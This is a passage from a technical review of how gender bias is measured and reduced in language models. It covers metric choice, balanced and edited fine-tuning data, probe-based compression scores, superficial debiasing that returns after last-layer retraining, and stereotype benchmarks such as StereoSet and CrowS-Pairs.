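The test consists of 1,002 passages from fiction, each naming two men and two women. Every passage has four versions: the original, one that exchanges the two men's names with each other and likewise the two women's, and two that also swap the genders. The bias score is:

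ΔI = I(across genders) − I(within genders)

I is the share of version pairs in which the system gets one version right and the other wrong. Subtracting the second term removes changes that come merely from using a different name, so a positive score means that gender itself affects the answers.

The simpler alternative is accuracy on the male versions minus accuracy on the female ones, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a system resolves only the male versions of one passage and only the female versions of another, its accuracy is 50% for both genders and the difference is zero, even though gender decided every answer. The two metrics, in percentage points, often disagree:

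| Model | Augmentation | Accuracy difference | ΔI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | None | 3.59 | 4.79 |
| | With placeholders | 1.90 | 2.30 |
| | With swapped names | 0.20 | 1.85 |
| BERT-large | None | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| | With placeholders | 2.99 | 1.75 |
| | With swapped names | 0.95 | 1.30 |
| SpanBERT-base | None | 2.30 | 2.54 |
| | With placeholders | 5.14 | 2.54 |
| | With swapped names | 0.95 | 1.25 |
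| SpanBERT-large | None | 1.85 | 1.50 |
| | With placeholders | 0.35 | 1.45 |
| | With swapped names | 0.65 | 0.15 |

For BERT-large, placeholders made the accuracy difference six times as large but reduced ΔI. Swapped names did better than placeholders on ΔI for all four models, probably because a system trained on "E1" and "E2" gets little training in treating "Tom" and "Julia" alike. WinoBias has no names, so testing on it could not have revealed this.

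### One model, several verdicts

Which metric matters most depends on the use. Orgad and Belinkov (2022) point out in *Choose Your Lenses* that a TPR gap in a CV filter means overlooking qualified people of one gender, so a developer might tolerate an FPR gap more readily. Oversampling, which narrowed the TPR gap and widened the FPR gap, could then be acceptable. For a toxicity filter the priorities could be reversed, because a false positive silences someone who did nothing wrong.

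The make-up of the test set can also change the conclusion about a model's fairness. Orgad and Belinkov fine-tuned RoBERTa on the unedited biographies and scored it on the original test set and on two others that had equal numbers of women and men in each occupation.

| Metric | Original test set | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed TPR gap | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| Correlation of TPR gap with share of women | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
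| Correlation of precision gap with share of women | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

The TPR scores barely moved, but the correlation for precision changed sign. Precision is the share of people given a label for whom that label is correct, so it depends on how many people of each kind are in the test set.

Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of female nurses, 70% of male nurses, 70% of female surgeons and 95% of male surgeons. In the corpus of 200, it labels 87 women as nurses and is right about 81 of them (93%). It labels 11 men as nurses and is right about 7 (64%). The precision gap for nurses favours women by 29 points. Given 100 people from each of these four groups, it labels 120 women as nurses and is right about 90 (75%), and labels 75 men as nurses and is right about 70 (93%). The gap now favours men by 18 points, although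 the classifier has not changed.

The sufficiency score is twelve times higher on one balanced test set than on the other, even though both have equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. Gender balance therefore can't explain the difference, but one cause may be how few people subsampling leaves in the rarest occupations. This makes subsampling's reduction of the score from 9.45 to 1.22 less impressive than it looks, and the smaller improvement in the TPR gap is a safer guide.

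Correlation scores don't reflect the size of the gaps, so they can hide an improvement. On WinoBias, augmentation cut the summed TPR gap by more than half, but the correlation fell only from 0.65 to 0.61. The correlation also depends on where the share of women in each occupation comes from. Women are 49% of the physicians in Bias in Bios but 38% in the labour statistics behind WinoBias, so a TPR gap that favours male physicians looks stereotypical by the labour statistics but unrelated to the stereotype by the Bias in Bios share.

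Neither source is clearly right, because the people described in a set of texts need not resemble the workforce. Orgad and colleagues had to use labour statistics for coreference because each occupation appears too rarely in OntoNotes to give reliable shares. When they tried them on the biographies, they had to drop six occupations that had no match in the statistics.

Few researchers report enough metrics to expose such conflicts. Orgad and Belinkov reviewed 36 papers on gender bias and found that about a third measured no extrinsic bias, and only two used more than three extrinsic metrics for a task. Orgad and Belinkov recommend using balanced test sets and either reporting several metrics or explaining why one is enough.

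### How skewed data change the ranking

The comparisons above each used one mix of training data per task. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) varied the mix and kept the test data fixed. It compared eight methods, but only two, subsampling and reweighting, adjust the data before training. The others change the training procedure or the model's internal representations.

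They set the mix with a single number, α:

P′(y, z) = (1 − α) × P(y, z) + α × Q(y, z)

P(y, z) is the share of the original data with label y and group z, and Q(y, z) is the share in a balanced set. The data are unchanged at α = 0 and balanced at α = 1, and the stereotype is reversed at α = 2. For example, if 90% of nurses in the original data were women, the share would be 50% at α = 1 and 10% at α = 2. One version of Q balances only the groups within each label, while another also makes the labels equally common.

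On tweets labelled happy or sad in equal numbers, nearly all the methods performed well no matter how strongly dialect was associated with mood. With the usual skew, subsampling and reweighting gave almost identical results. Subsampling cut the TPR gap from 39.2 points to 13.1, reweighting cut it to 13.8, and both raised accuracy from 72.5% to about 76%.

Reweighting and subsampling began to differ in accuracy when 90% of the training tweets were happy. Reweighting was one of the two most accurate methods and subsampling was not, though both still kept the gap steady. The difference probably has more to do with the balance each method aimed for than with the technique itself. Han and colleagues weighted all four combinations of mood and dialect equally, which also made up for the shortage of sad tweets, whereas their subsampling preserved the nine-to-one ratio. Making up for the shortage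 probably helped accuracy because half of the test tweets were sad.

When Han and colleagues varied only the share of women within each occupation in the biographies, most methods achieved similar results, but subsampling did worse because it discarded so much data. Subsampling worked well for Orgad and colleagues, but Han and colleagues also preserved the relative sizes of the occupations, which meant discarding far more biographies.

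Very small groups can make subsampling useless. In a set of 2,883 Facebook posts rated for emotional intensity, a model trained on the subsampled posts made predictions that did not correlate with the real ratings. The correlation was 0.63 for a model trained on the unedited data and 0.62 for one trained with reweighting.

Han and colleagues conclude that no method is best for all data. But before choosing a method, a developer can predict some of the problems by counting the examples in each combination of group and label.

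Augmentation is an obvious alternative where a group is too small. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) needed training sets of 1,100 paralegals and 1,100 attorneys with various proportions of women. Bias in Bios had only 173 male paralegals for training, so the researchers created more by editing the gender in existing biographies. An even split would require 550 male paralegals, at least 377 of them created from women's biographies. These edited biographies keep the women's proxies for gender, so they are not equivalent to real men's biographies.

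How well a method works also depends on the source of the bias. Adversarial training was among the best methods on the biographies, but when Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys applied it to CV scores that deliberately penalised women, it left a gap of 19 to 49 points across five embedding models. Scrubbing left a gap of 9 to 21 points across the models they tested. Average recall was similar.

### What each method costs in accuracy

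The table compares the methods' trade-offs on Bias in Bios. The studies combine gaps in true positive rate (TPR) in different ways, so the table gives the percentage by which each method reduced its own study's measure.

| Method | Study | Change in accuracy | Reduction in TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing | Orgad and colleagues | −1.0 points | 16% |
| Scrubbing | Prost and colleagues | −1.4 points | 23% |
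| Scrubbing | Panda and colleagues | −0.1 points | 29% |
| Scrubbing with proxies (D-Bias) | Panda and colleagues | −1.6 points | 39% |
| Oversampling | Orgad and colleagues | −0.9 points | 10% |
| Subsampling | Orgad and colleagues | none | 33% |
| Subsampling, occupation sizes preserved | Han and colleagues, *Balancing out Bias* | −2.9 points | 39% |
| Augmentation | Tokpo and colleagues | −0.1 points | 10% |

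The losses of accuracy are mostly small, and a larger reduction in the gap does not always require a larger loss. The two results for subsampling differ partly because the teams discarded different amounts of data, and partly because only Orgad and colleagues used a balanced test set, on which a model loses no accuracy when it stops using gender as a shortcut.

In the WinoBias experiment, augmentation either left coreference performance unchanged or improved it. In *Counter-GAP*, swapping names as well lowered F1 on OntoNotes for all four models, by at most 0.8 points, but raised accuracy on the fiction passages by 0.8 to 5.5 points.

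## What a pre-trained model keeps after its fine-tuning data are edited

A fine-tuned classifier has two parts. The encoder is the pre-trained language model, which turns a text into a list of numbers called a representation. A much smaller classification layer then turns those numbers into a label.

Edited training data can change either the encoder or the classification layer. If they mostly change the classification layer, the predictions become fairer, but the encoder keeps the gender information that made the predictions unfair. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. They looked for it by measuring how much gender information remained in the encoder, and then by attaching a new classification layer to it.

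### Probes and compression

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict gender from the representations while the encoder stays fixed. Its accuracy can mislead, because the probe can memorise its training examples. Orgad and colleagues therefore used a score that also depends on how many examples the probe needs.

The score comes from information theory. Imagine sending someone the genders of n people whose representations they already have. The test set has equal numbers of women and men, so each gender costs one bit to send if the representations are no help. The sender transmits the first 2% of the genders at that price. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on those people and use them to predict the next block, up to 3% of the data. If the probe gives the true gender a probability of 90%, sending it costs only −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits. If the probe gives it 10%, the cost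 is 3.3 bits. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat this with larger and larger blocks. Compression is the cost without the probe divided by the cost with it:

compression = n / (n₁ + Σ −log₂ pᵢ)

Here n₁ is the size of the first block, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe gave to the true gender of each later person i. A score of 1 means that the representations did not reduce the number of bits needed to encode gender, and a score of 4 means that each person's gender took a quarter of a bit on average.

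| Encoder | Compression | Approximate bits per person |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, not fine-tuned | 10.1 | 0.10 |
| Random weights, no training | 5.6 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on unedited biographies | 4.1 | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuned with oversampling | 8.5 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned with subsampling | 3.6 | 0.28 |
| Fine-tuned with scrubbing | 1.7 | 0.59 |

Even an encoder with random weights scored 5.6, probably because traces of "he" and "she" pass through it. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score from 10.1 to 4.1, so learning to predict occupations made gender harder to extract, even though gender helps predict them. Subsampling, which had produced the fairest predictions, made no significant further difference. Oversampling left gender much easier to extract than ordinary fine-tuning did.

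Scrubbing had by far the lowest score, but the probe's texts may partly explain this. Orgad and colleagues compare the probe's accuracy after scrubbing with its accuracy on "non-scrubbed data", which suggests that they scrubbed the probe's biographies too. If so, the encoder had fewer signs of gender to encode, regardless of what it had learned.

CEAT, an older kind of intrinsic metric, did not detect these differences. It measures whether words about careers lie closer to men's names in the representations, and words about family closer to women's. The four fine-tuned encoders scored between 0.22 and 0.29, with no significant differences. CEAT used sentences from Reddit, whereas the probe used biographies like those the classifier labels.

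### Retraining only the last layer

Orgad and colleagues tested whether the remaining gender information could bring the bias back. They froze the weights of each fine-tuned encoder, replaced the classification layer and trained the new one on the original, unedited biographies. They did this ten times for each of ten encoders per method.

The table shows the correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women, and the sum of the gaps across all 28 occupations (1.00 means 100 percentage points).

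| Data used for the encoder | Correlation before | Correlation after | Summed gap before | Summed gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.76 | 0.78 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| Oversampling | 0.73 | 0.81 | 2.15 | 2.59 |
| Subsampling | 0.32 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.16 |
| Scrubbing | 0.70 | 0.71 | 2.02 | 1.99 |

(These figures come from the full results in the paper's appendix. The summary table in the main text prints some different values, such as a sufficiency score of 1.32 after subsampling and retraining, where the appendix has 8.37.)

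The stereotyped pattern returned almost completely after subsampling, while the modest benefit of scrubbing remained. With the new layer, scrubbing had a smaller summed gap than subsampling, reversing their original order. Oversampling ended up worse than leaving the data unedited.

Orgad and colleagues describe the effect of subsampling as "primarily cosmetic". The correlation supports this description better than the size of the gaps does. Before retraining, the summed gap was 0.79 lower with subsampling than with unedited data. After retraining, it was still 0.32 lower, so about 40% of the benefit remained. The FPR gap, however, rose from the smallest of the four (0.030) to the largest (0.081).

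### How a new layer brings the bias back

The invented corpus of 200 biographies shows how this can happen. Suppose that an encoder passes on only two facts about each text: whether it contains "operates", which appears in 80% of surgeons' biographies and no nurse's, and whether the pronoun is "he" or "she". The classification layer gives each fact a weight and adds the weights up. A positive total means "surgeon" and a negative one means "nurse". The best weights are logarithms of how much more common each fact is among surgeons than among nurses:

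| Fact | Weight, original data | Weight, balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| "he" | ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08 | ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 |
| "she" | ln(0.2/0.9) = −1.50 | ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 |
| no "operates" | ln(0.2/1) = −1.61 | ln(0.2/1) = −1.61 |

With balanced data, everyone without "operates" gets a total of −1.61 and the label "nurse", whatever their gender, so both TPR gaps are zero. If a developer retrains this layer on the original corpus and leaves the encoder unchanged, the pronouns regain their weights. A man without "operates" then gets 0.47 and is labelled "surgeon", while a woman without it gets −3.11 and is labelled "nurse". The gaps again add up to 120 points.

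An encoder that passed on "operates" but not the pronoun would be safe from this. Scrubbing encourages such an encoder, because the pronoun never appears in training and so cannot help reduce errors. But training does not force the encoder to suppress a pronoun that appears later, as De-Arteaga and colleagues found when they gave unscrubbed biographies to their recurrent network.

Real encoders output hundreds of numbers, most of which mix several facts. But Orgad and colleagues showed that the classification layer alone can do most of the debiasing. When they trained only this layer, on a RoBERTa encoder that had never been fine-tuned, subsampling lowered the correlation from 0.84 to 0.16. The encoder's compression score was 10.1 with and without subsampling.

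### The same test on coreference

For coreference, Orgad and colleagues probed the representations of job titles in WinoBias sentences with the pronouns masked. The probe had to predict whether each job was stereotypically male or female, and each new block of data contained occupations it had not seen. The scores therefore measure stereotypes about jobs rather than information about a particular person, and are not comparable with the scores for biographies.

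| Training data | Compression | F1 difference before retraining | F1 difference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.0 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Anonymisation | 2.1 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Augmentation | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Both | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

RoBERTa scored only 0.96 before fine-tuning. A score below 1 means that the probe was often confidently wrong about new occupations. Fine-tuning on unedited coreference data from news and conversations doubled the score, so these data seem to have made the stereotypes easier to extract. Counterfactual augmentation prevented about half of the increase.

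More than half of augmentation's benefit survived retraining. Augmentation combined with anonymisation kept about three-quarters of its benefit, although it had been no better than augmentation alone before retraining. Anonymisation may therefore make augmentation's benefit more durable, but a model trained on data that had only been anonymised was significantly more biased after retraining than one trained on unedited data.

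### When superficial debiasing matters

If an employer uses the subsampled classifier and never changes it, applicants are affected by its predictions, not by the information a probe could find in its encoder. If tests on realistic applications show small gaps, that information does no harm through this classifier. Orgad and colleagues accept that bias inside a model is "only theoretically harmful" without evidence from a real task.

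Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that a model's associations can be independent of the fairness of its performance. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, likewise treat representations that encode a protected attribute and predictions that are worse for some groups as different sources of harm.

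*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) proves that if every combination of label and group is equally common, a classifier that leaks nothing about the group satisfies three standard definitions of fairness, including equal TPRs. But the paper calls zero leakage "far from trivial" to achieve. Hiding the group also isn't necessary to keep the gap small, since balanced training did so even when Han and colleagues gave a classifier each person's group as an extra input.

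Removing all group information from a model's representations may even be undesirable. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) question whether medical imaging models should be required not to encode age, race and sex. They point out that if representations have the same distribution in every group, the model's predictions must be unrelated to the group (independence). Even a perfect classifier would fail this criterion on the 200 biographies. A less demanding requirement is that the representations contain no information about gender among people in the same occupation.

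Superficial debiasing becomes a problem when someone reuses the encoder. An employer might add new occupations and, to save money, train only a new classification layer on fresh applications. If nobody balances those applications, the layer can relearn the stereotype. A company might also publish its encoder as a debiased model, and other developers might therefore not check their own data.

The danger depends on the new data as well as the encoder. Orgad and colleagues deliberately retrained on biased biographies. When they used balanced ones, even the RoBERTa encoder they never fine-tuned had a summed gap about as small as the fully fine-tuned model's. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports a similar repair in image recognition, where retraining the last layer can stop a network from relying on misleading correlations.

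Orgad and colleagues recommend compression as a warning sign, especially when a developer has little test data. On biographies, it is a poor substitute for testing the finished classifier, because it explained only 5% of how much the summed TPR gap varied between fine-tuned models. After retraining, it explained 45%, so it is a better guide to the risks of reuse. Compression did much better on coreference, explaining 82% of the variation before retraining and 75% after.

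### Debiasing that carries over to a new task

A harder test of durability is to fine-tune the whole model again on different data. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) did this in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset while reducing bias, then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the whole model on a second dataset without debiasing.

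The first stage used adversarial training for gender, which penalises representations that reveal it. For hate speech, it penalised the model for relying on words such as "Muslim". Both methods act directly on the model's internal workings and leave the data unedited, so their results do not show how long the effects of subsampling or augmentation would last.

The table compares three ways of training a model for the same final task. The bias score for hate speech is the total that Dixon and colleagues used for toxic comments, based on each identity term's false positive rate in template sentences. For coreference, the bias score is the F1 difference on WinoBias.

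| First dataset → second dataset | No first stage | First stage without debiasing | First stage with debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Hate speech, Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Biographies → coreference | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

(Gab is a social network and Stormfront a white supremacist forum.)

Much of the improvement on hate speech came from training on a second hate speech dataset, and debiasing added a little more. Reducing bias during the final training worked far better, with scores of 4.2 on Gab and 3.8 on Stormfront. On coreference, the debiased biography model was less biased than the ordinary biography model but more biased than RoBERTa without the biography training.

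Little of the benefit lasted even when the task stayed the same. Jin and colleagues split the biographies evenly between the two stages. Adversarial training during the final stage cut the average TPR difference from 13.8 to 9.6 points. When they used it only in the first stage, the difference was 12.0 points, compared with 12.6 after a first stage without debiasing.

When the debiased encoder was frozen to preserve its fairness, bias fell on Gab but not on Stormfront, and the models became less accurate on both. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder has less capacity to learn the new task, so the model relies on simple but misleading correlations.

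Fine-tuning can also overwrite bias from pre-training. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, pre-trained an image network to recognise gender, then fine-tuned it to detect 11 other attributes in photographs of celebrities. After fine-tuning on 1,024 photographs, the network was more biased on only four of the attributes than networks with less gendered pre-training. The bias was most likely to persist when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender or hard to see. For bags under the eyes, the most affected attribute, the difference disappeared with about 4,096 photographs.

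Wang and Russakovsky could also correct the bias by changing the fine-tuning data. In one case, raising women's share of the photographs with an attribute from 20% to 30% cut the bias almost in half without hurting performance. They retrained every layer, and they suspect that an earlier study found more persistent bias because it froze some layers.

### The case that balancing does not work

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022) provides the strongest evidence against balancing a pre-trained language model's data. Steed, Panda and colleagues asked whether stereotypes from pre-training cause unfair predictions after fine-tuning. For each occupation, they measured the logarithm of the ratio of women's true positive rate to men's, so zero means the rates are equal.

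Changing the pre-trained model made surprisingly little difference to bias. Replacing RoBERTa's weights with random ones before fine-tuning it on biographies lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the model's biases across occupations correlated at 0.93 with those of the standard model. A method that removes gender stereotypes from the embeddings before fine-tuning left the classifier 1.3 times as likely to identify surgeons correctly if they were male than if they were female.

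They then used a regression to compare the two possible sources of bias:

log(TPR ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × stereotype + β₂ × share of women + f + c

The stereotype score measures how much more strongly the pre-trained model associates an occupation with "she" than with "he", in sentences such as "she is a nurse". The share of women comes from the fine-tuning data. The terms f and c account for differences between sentence templates and between versions of the model.

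For the standard model, the stereotype score and the templates explained 3% of the variation in bias. Adding the share of women raised this to 50%. Across all the pre-trained versions, the coefficient for the share of women (β₂) was 0.63, so an occupation with ten percentage points more women had a TPR ratio about 6.5% higher. The coefficient for stereotypes was −0.02, so with the share of women held constant, a stronger association with women went with a very slightly lower ratio for women.

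These figures are less precise than they look. The regression for the standard model has 140 data points, but they come from only 28 occupations, each appearing once for each of five templates with the same TPR ratio. The regression also compares different occupations. Nurses' biographies differ from surgeons' in many ways besides the share of women, so the coefficient may not predict the effect of changing that share.

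When Steed and colleagues subsampled the biographies to equalise women and men within each occupation, the biases before and after had a correlation of 0.94. If the share of women caused the bias, raising it from about 15% to 50% in surgeons' biographies would raise the TPR ratio by about 25%, enough to close most of the gap. They concluded that the share of women is only a proxy for bias in the data, because resampling doesn't change how people write about women and men.

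Baksi and colleagues reached the same conclusion with BERT but give no figure for the correlation. But Orgad and colleagues cut the summed gap by a third with the same kind of subsampling. Han and colleagues got a similar reduction with a BERT encoder that they never fine-tuned.

### Testing explanations for the conflict

The test sets are an unlikely cause. Orgad and colleagues balanced theirs, but the TPR for female surgeons depends only on female surgeons, so discarding men from the test set makes the estimates noisier without changing the expected value of that TPR.

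The choice of statistic could matter more. A correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps, so it would be 1 even if balancing cut every gap by a third. Steed and colleagues' 0.94 is compatible with the reduction in size that Orgad and colleagues found. However, Steed and colleagues also plotted the bias of four occupations as they progressively evened out the numbers of women and men, and described the effect as small, so the statistic is probably not the whole explanation.

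It also can't easily explain the change in the pattern of the gaps. In Orgad and colleagues' experiment, subsampling lowered the correlation between the gaps and the share of women from 0.76 to 0.32. If the old and new gaps had a correlation of 0.94, as in Steed and colleagues' experiment, the new correlation with the share of women could not fall below:

0.76 × 0.94 − √[(1 − 0.76²) × (1 − 0.94²)] = 0.49

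This check is rough, because one team measured differences between true positive rates and the other measured ratios. But it suggests that balancing really had different effects in the two experiments.

One difference is the amount of training. Orgad and colleagues trained for ten epochs (passes through the data). Steed and colleagues report three epochs in one place and five in another, with a learning rate that appears to be ten times lower, and Baksi and colleagues used three. A model with less training may keep more of its original associations. But balancing worked for Orgad and colleagues and for Han and colleagues even when the encoder did not change. If short training is the cause, the problem may therefore be a classification layer that has not finished learning, rather than the encoder.

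Differences in the text are a more promising explanation. Steed et al. and Baksi et al. started with scrubbed biographies, whereas Orgad et al. balanced biographies that still contained names and pronouns. Balancing stops a model from using "she" as evidence of nursing, but scrubbed biographies no longer contain "she". In the invented corpus with "operates", scrubbing alone closes both gaps, so balancing cannot reduce them further.

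Real scrubbed biographies still contain proxies, and Baksi and colleagues reduced bias further by deleting 75 of them. But balancing reliably neutralises only proxies whose frequency depends on gender alone. If most of the bias in scrubbed text comes from other differences between women and men, such as their specialisms, balancing will do little to reduce it.

No experiment has yet separated these explanations. The obvious test would balance both the original and the scrubbed biographies, train the same model on each for the same length of time, and report the size of every gap. For now, the evidence supports balancing text that contains explicit markers. A developer who has already scrubbed the text may not get the same benefit from balancing it.

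### Toxic comments, with and without pre-training

Pre-training matters more for toxic comments. Steed and colleagues removed from the fine-tuning data either all comments that mentioned any of about 50 identity terms or only the toxic ones. They then compared the false positive rates for these terms with those of a standard RoBERTa classifier.

| Model | Comments removed | Correlation with the standard model's biases |
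|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | Toxic mentions | 0.99 |
| Pre-trained | All mentions | 0.93 |
| Random starting weights | None | 0.64 |
| Random starting weights | Toxic mentions | −0.11 |
| Random starting weights | All mentions | 0.09 |

A pre-trained model can learn before fine-tuning that "gay" often appears in hostile text. Steed and colleagues' model labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, and they suggest it had learned this from insults on the web. A model with random starting weights has had no pre-training, so if every mention is removed from the fine-tuning data, it has no examples from which to learn that the word is toxic. But even a few remaining mentions were enough for it to develop the usual biases.

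These correlations have the same weakness as the one for biographies. Steed and colleagues also report that, for pre-trained models fine-tuned on edited data, a 10% decrease in mentions of a term went with a 7.2% decrease in its false positive rate. The edits may therefore have lowered the rates somewhat without changing which terms had the highest rates.

Giving up pre-training is not a practical remedy, because accuracy on the comments was 67.4% without it, compared with 94.3% for the standard model. About nine in ten comments in this dataset are harmless, so a filter that approved everything would score above 67.4% on the usual mix. Deleting the word gives the model no examples that contradict a pre-trained association. A developer who wants to correct the association needs to add such examples, as Dixon and colleagues did with harmless passages.

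Bias can also survive a change in the data for reasons other than pre-training. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) reweighted datasets of sentence pairs to weaken the association between individual words and labels. RoBERTa-large still showed strong evidence of bias on two of the three datasets. So did older recurrent networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data, including on the third dataset, where RoBERTa did not. Those networks had no pre-training, so their bias must have come from the reweighted data or from the training itself. The study measured the strength of the evidence for bias rather than the size of the bias, so it does not show how much the reweighting helped.

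*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) looked for lasting biases in OLMo 3's written answers, using 4,442 groups of opinion questions that have several reasonable answers. It calls a preference for one answer deep if it survives rewording of the question, and shallow if it does not. Further fine-tuning to reduce the preferences lowered deep bias by 4.5 percentage points and shallow bias by 10.3. Changing the prompt instead lowered them by 1.6 and 5.8 points. These preferences are not necessarily about gender or race, but the same method could test whether a model debiased with edited data still favours one group when a user rewords the question.

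## Edited data and the behaviour of generative language models

A classifier that predicts occupations from biographies is either right or wrong each time, so researchers can count its errors for women and men. A generative model has many acceptable ways to give career advice or continue a story, so there is no true positive rate to compare. Bias can appear in the facts the model includes, in how capable its text implies the reader is, or in whether it writes "he" or "she". Researchers therefore usually test such models on fixed sets of questions or sentences.

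### BBQ, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

BBQ (the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering) consists of multiple-choice questions. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example in which two people enter a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and the other in a wheelchair. The model must say who was unable to understand the discussion, and the right answer is that there is not enough information. Other questions include the missing facts and test whether a stereotype overrides them. According to *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), BBQ has 58,492 questions in 11 categories, and half of the questions are ambiguous. Its bias score is zero if the model's answers lean neither towards stereotypes nor against them.

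StereoSet gives a model a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless option, and covers gender, race, religion and profession. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of sentences in nine categories, and one sentence in each pair is more stereotyped than the other. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) counts 262 of these pairs as being about gender. On both tests, the ideal score is 50, which means no overall preference for stereotypes.

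A broken model can also score 50. Parihar and colleagues tested a version of BERT from which another method had removed gender information. It preferred the stereotype in 49.2% of cases, but it preferred a meaningful option to a meaningless one in only 50.3%, no better than tossing a coin. StereoSet therefore also has a combined score:

ICAT = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

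On this measure, a perfect model scores 100 and one that chooses at random scores 50. Swapping gender words from a list lowered BERT's score from 64.0 to 56.7 and raised GPT-2's from 57.0 to 59.4, although it reduced stereotyping in both.

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs compare the probabilities a model assigns to prewritten texts, which is only indirect evidence of what it would write. Parihar and colleagues also examined GPT-2's predictions for the next word. Among its 20 most probable gendered words, the most common counts were 7 male and 13 female before augmentation, and 8 male and 12 female after.

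### Augmentation on models of up to 8 billion parameters

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, used augmentation as a baseline for a method of their own, BiasUnlearn. BiasUnlearn trains a model to make stereotyped sentences less probable and anti-stereotyped ones more probable, while penalising changes in its predictions for unrelated text. If the score for one kind of bias falls below 50, the two sets of sentences change places. These are the gender scores:

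| Model | StereoSet: original | Augmentation | BiasUnlearn | CrowS-Pairs: original | Augmentation | BiasUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 65.6 | 63.7 | 52.4 | 59.2 | 59.5 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | 65.3 | 67.1 | 53.9 | 59.2 | 59.9 | 53.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.8 | 52.0 | 51.4 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3 | 69.1 | 54.7 | 60.3 | 40.1 | 49.6 |

Augmentation looks erratic here, but Liu and colleagues tested an unusual version of it. They used StereoSet's anti-stereotypical sentences as the counterfactual examples instead of swapping gender words in ordinary text, and they do not describe adding the stereotyped originals. Training on anti-stereotypes alone could explain why Llama 3 8B's CrowS-Pairs score ended almost as far below 50 as it had started above it. In the invented corpus of 200 biographies, training only on swapped copies also reversed the stereotype.

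Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, which is closer to ordinary augmentation. This did not push the score below 50, but it reduced bias less than BiasUnlearn did.

The StereoSet results overstate how well both methods work, because the training sentences came from another part of the same benchmark. Any fine-tuning can also change a benchmark score, so a difference between the original and the debiased model does not show that the edited data caused it.

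### A pipeline for editing general text

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, separated these two effects. They took Small Heap, a collection of 50 million tokens from web pages, news and Wikipedia, and edited it separately for gender, age and religion.

Their pipeline first needs lists of words for each group, which GPT-4.1 proposed and a person checked. A program then counts how often each group's words occur and calculates an imbalance score:

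DR = ½ × Σ |share of group i − 1/M|

M is the number of groups. Small Heap contained 235,461 female words and 592,243 male ones, or 28% and 72%, so the score for gender was 0.22. With two groups, the score ranges from 0 to 0.5.

In the third step, one language model flags sentences that might contain a stereotype, and a larger one analyses how they are worded, for example whether they generalise about a whole group. The program then deletes the most strongly stereotyped sentences. For gender, this removed 13,452 of about 510,000 sentences that mentioned women or men.

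The last step is a form of counterfactual augmentation that replaces sentences instead of adding copies. It changes words for the larger group into words for smaller ones, so for gender it changes male words into female ones but not the reverse. The simple version changes each eligible sentence with a probability of 50%. The checked version skips sentences about politics and history, usually uses a language model to choose the replacement word, and rejects results that are ungrammatical or false. It also aims to change only as many sentences as are needed to balance the groups.

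| Attribute | Imbalance before | After simple swap | After checked swap | Correct decisions, simple | Correct decisions, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.216 | 0.121 | 0.080 | 40% | 77% |
| Age | 0.355 | 0.054 | 0.334 | 23% | 78% |
| Religion | 0.409 | 0.217 | 0.378 | 6% | 46% |

The last two columns come from one person's judgement of 100 sentences, and count a sentence that the program rightly left alone as correct. The checked version did better on both measures for gender, but it hardly reduced the imbalance for age or religion. Augmentation does not extend easily beyond gender because, as Görge and colleagues explain, "The engineer said she would review the code" works equally well with "he", whereas writers seldom mention someone's age or religion unless it matters to the sentence.

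### What the edited text did to the models

Görge and colleagues tested the effect on models only for gender. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The models learned to predict the next token, as in pre-training. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned each model on a similar quantity of unedited sentences about women and men from the same collection.

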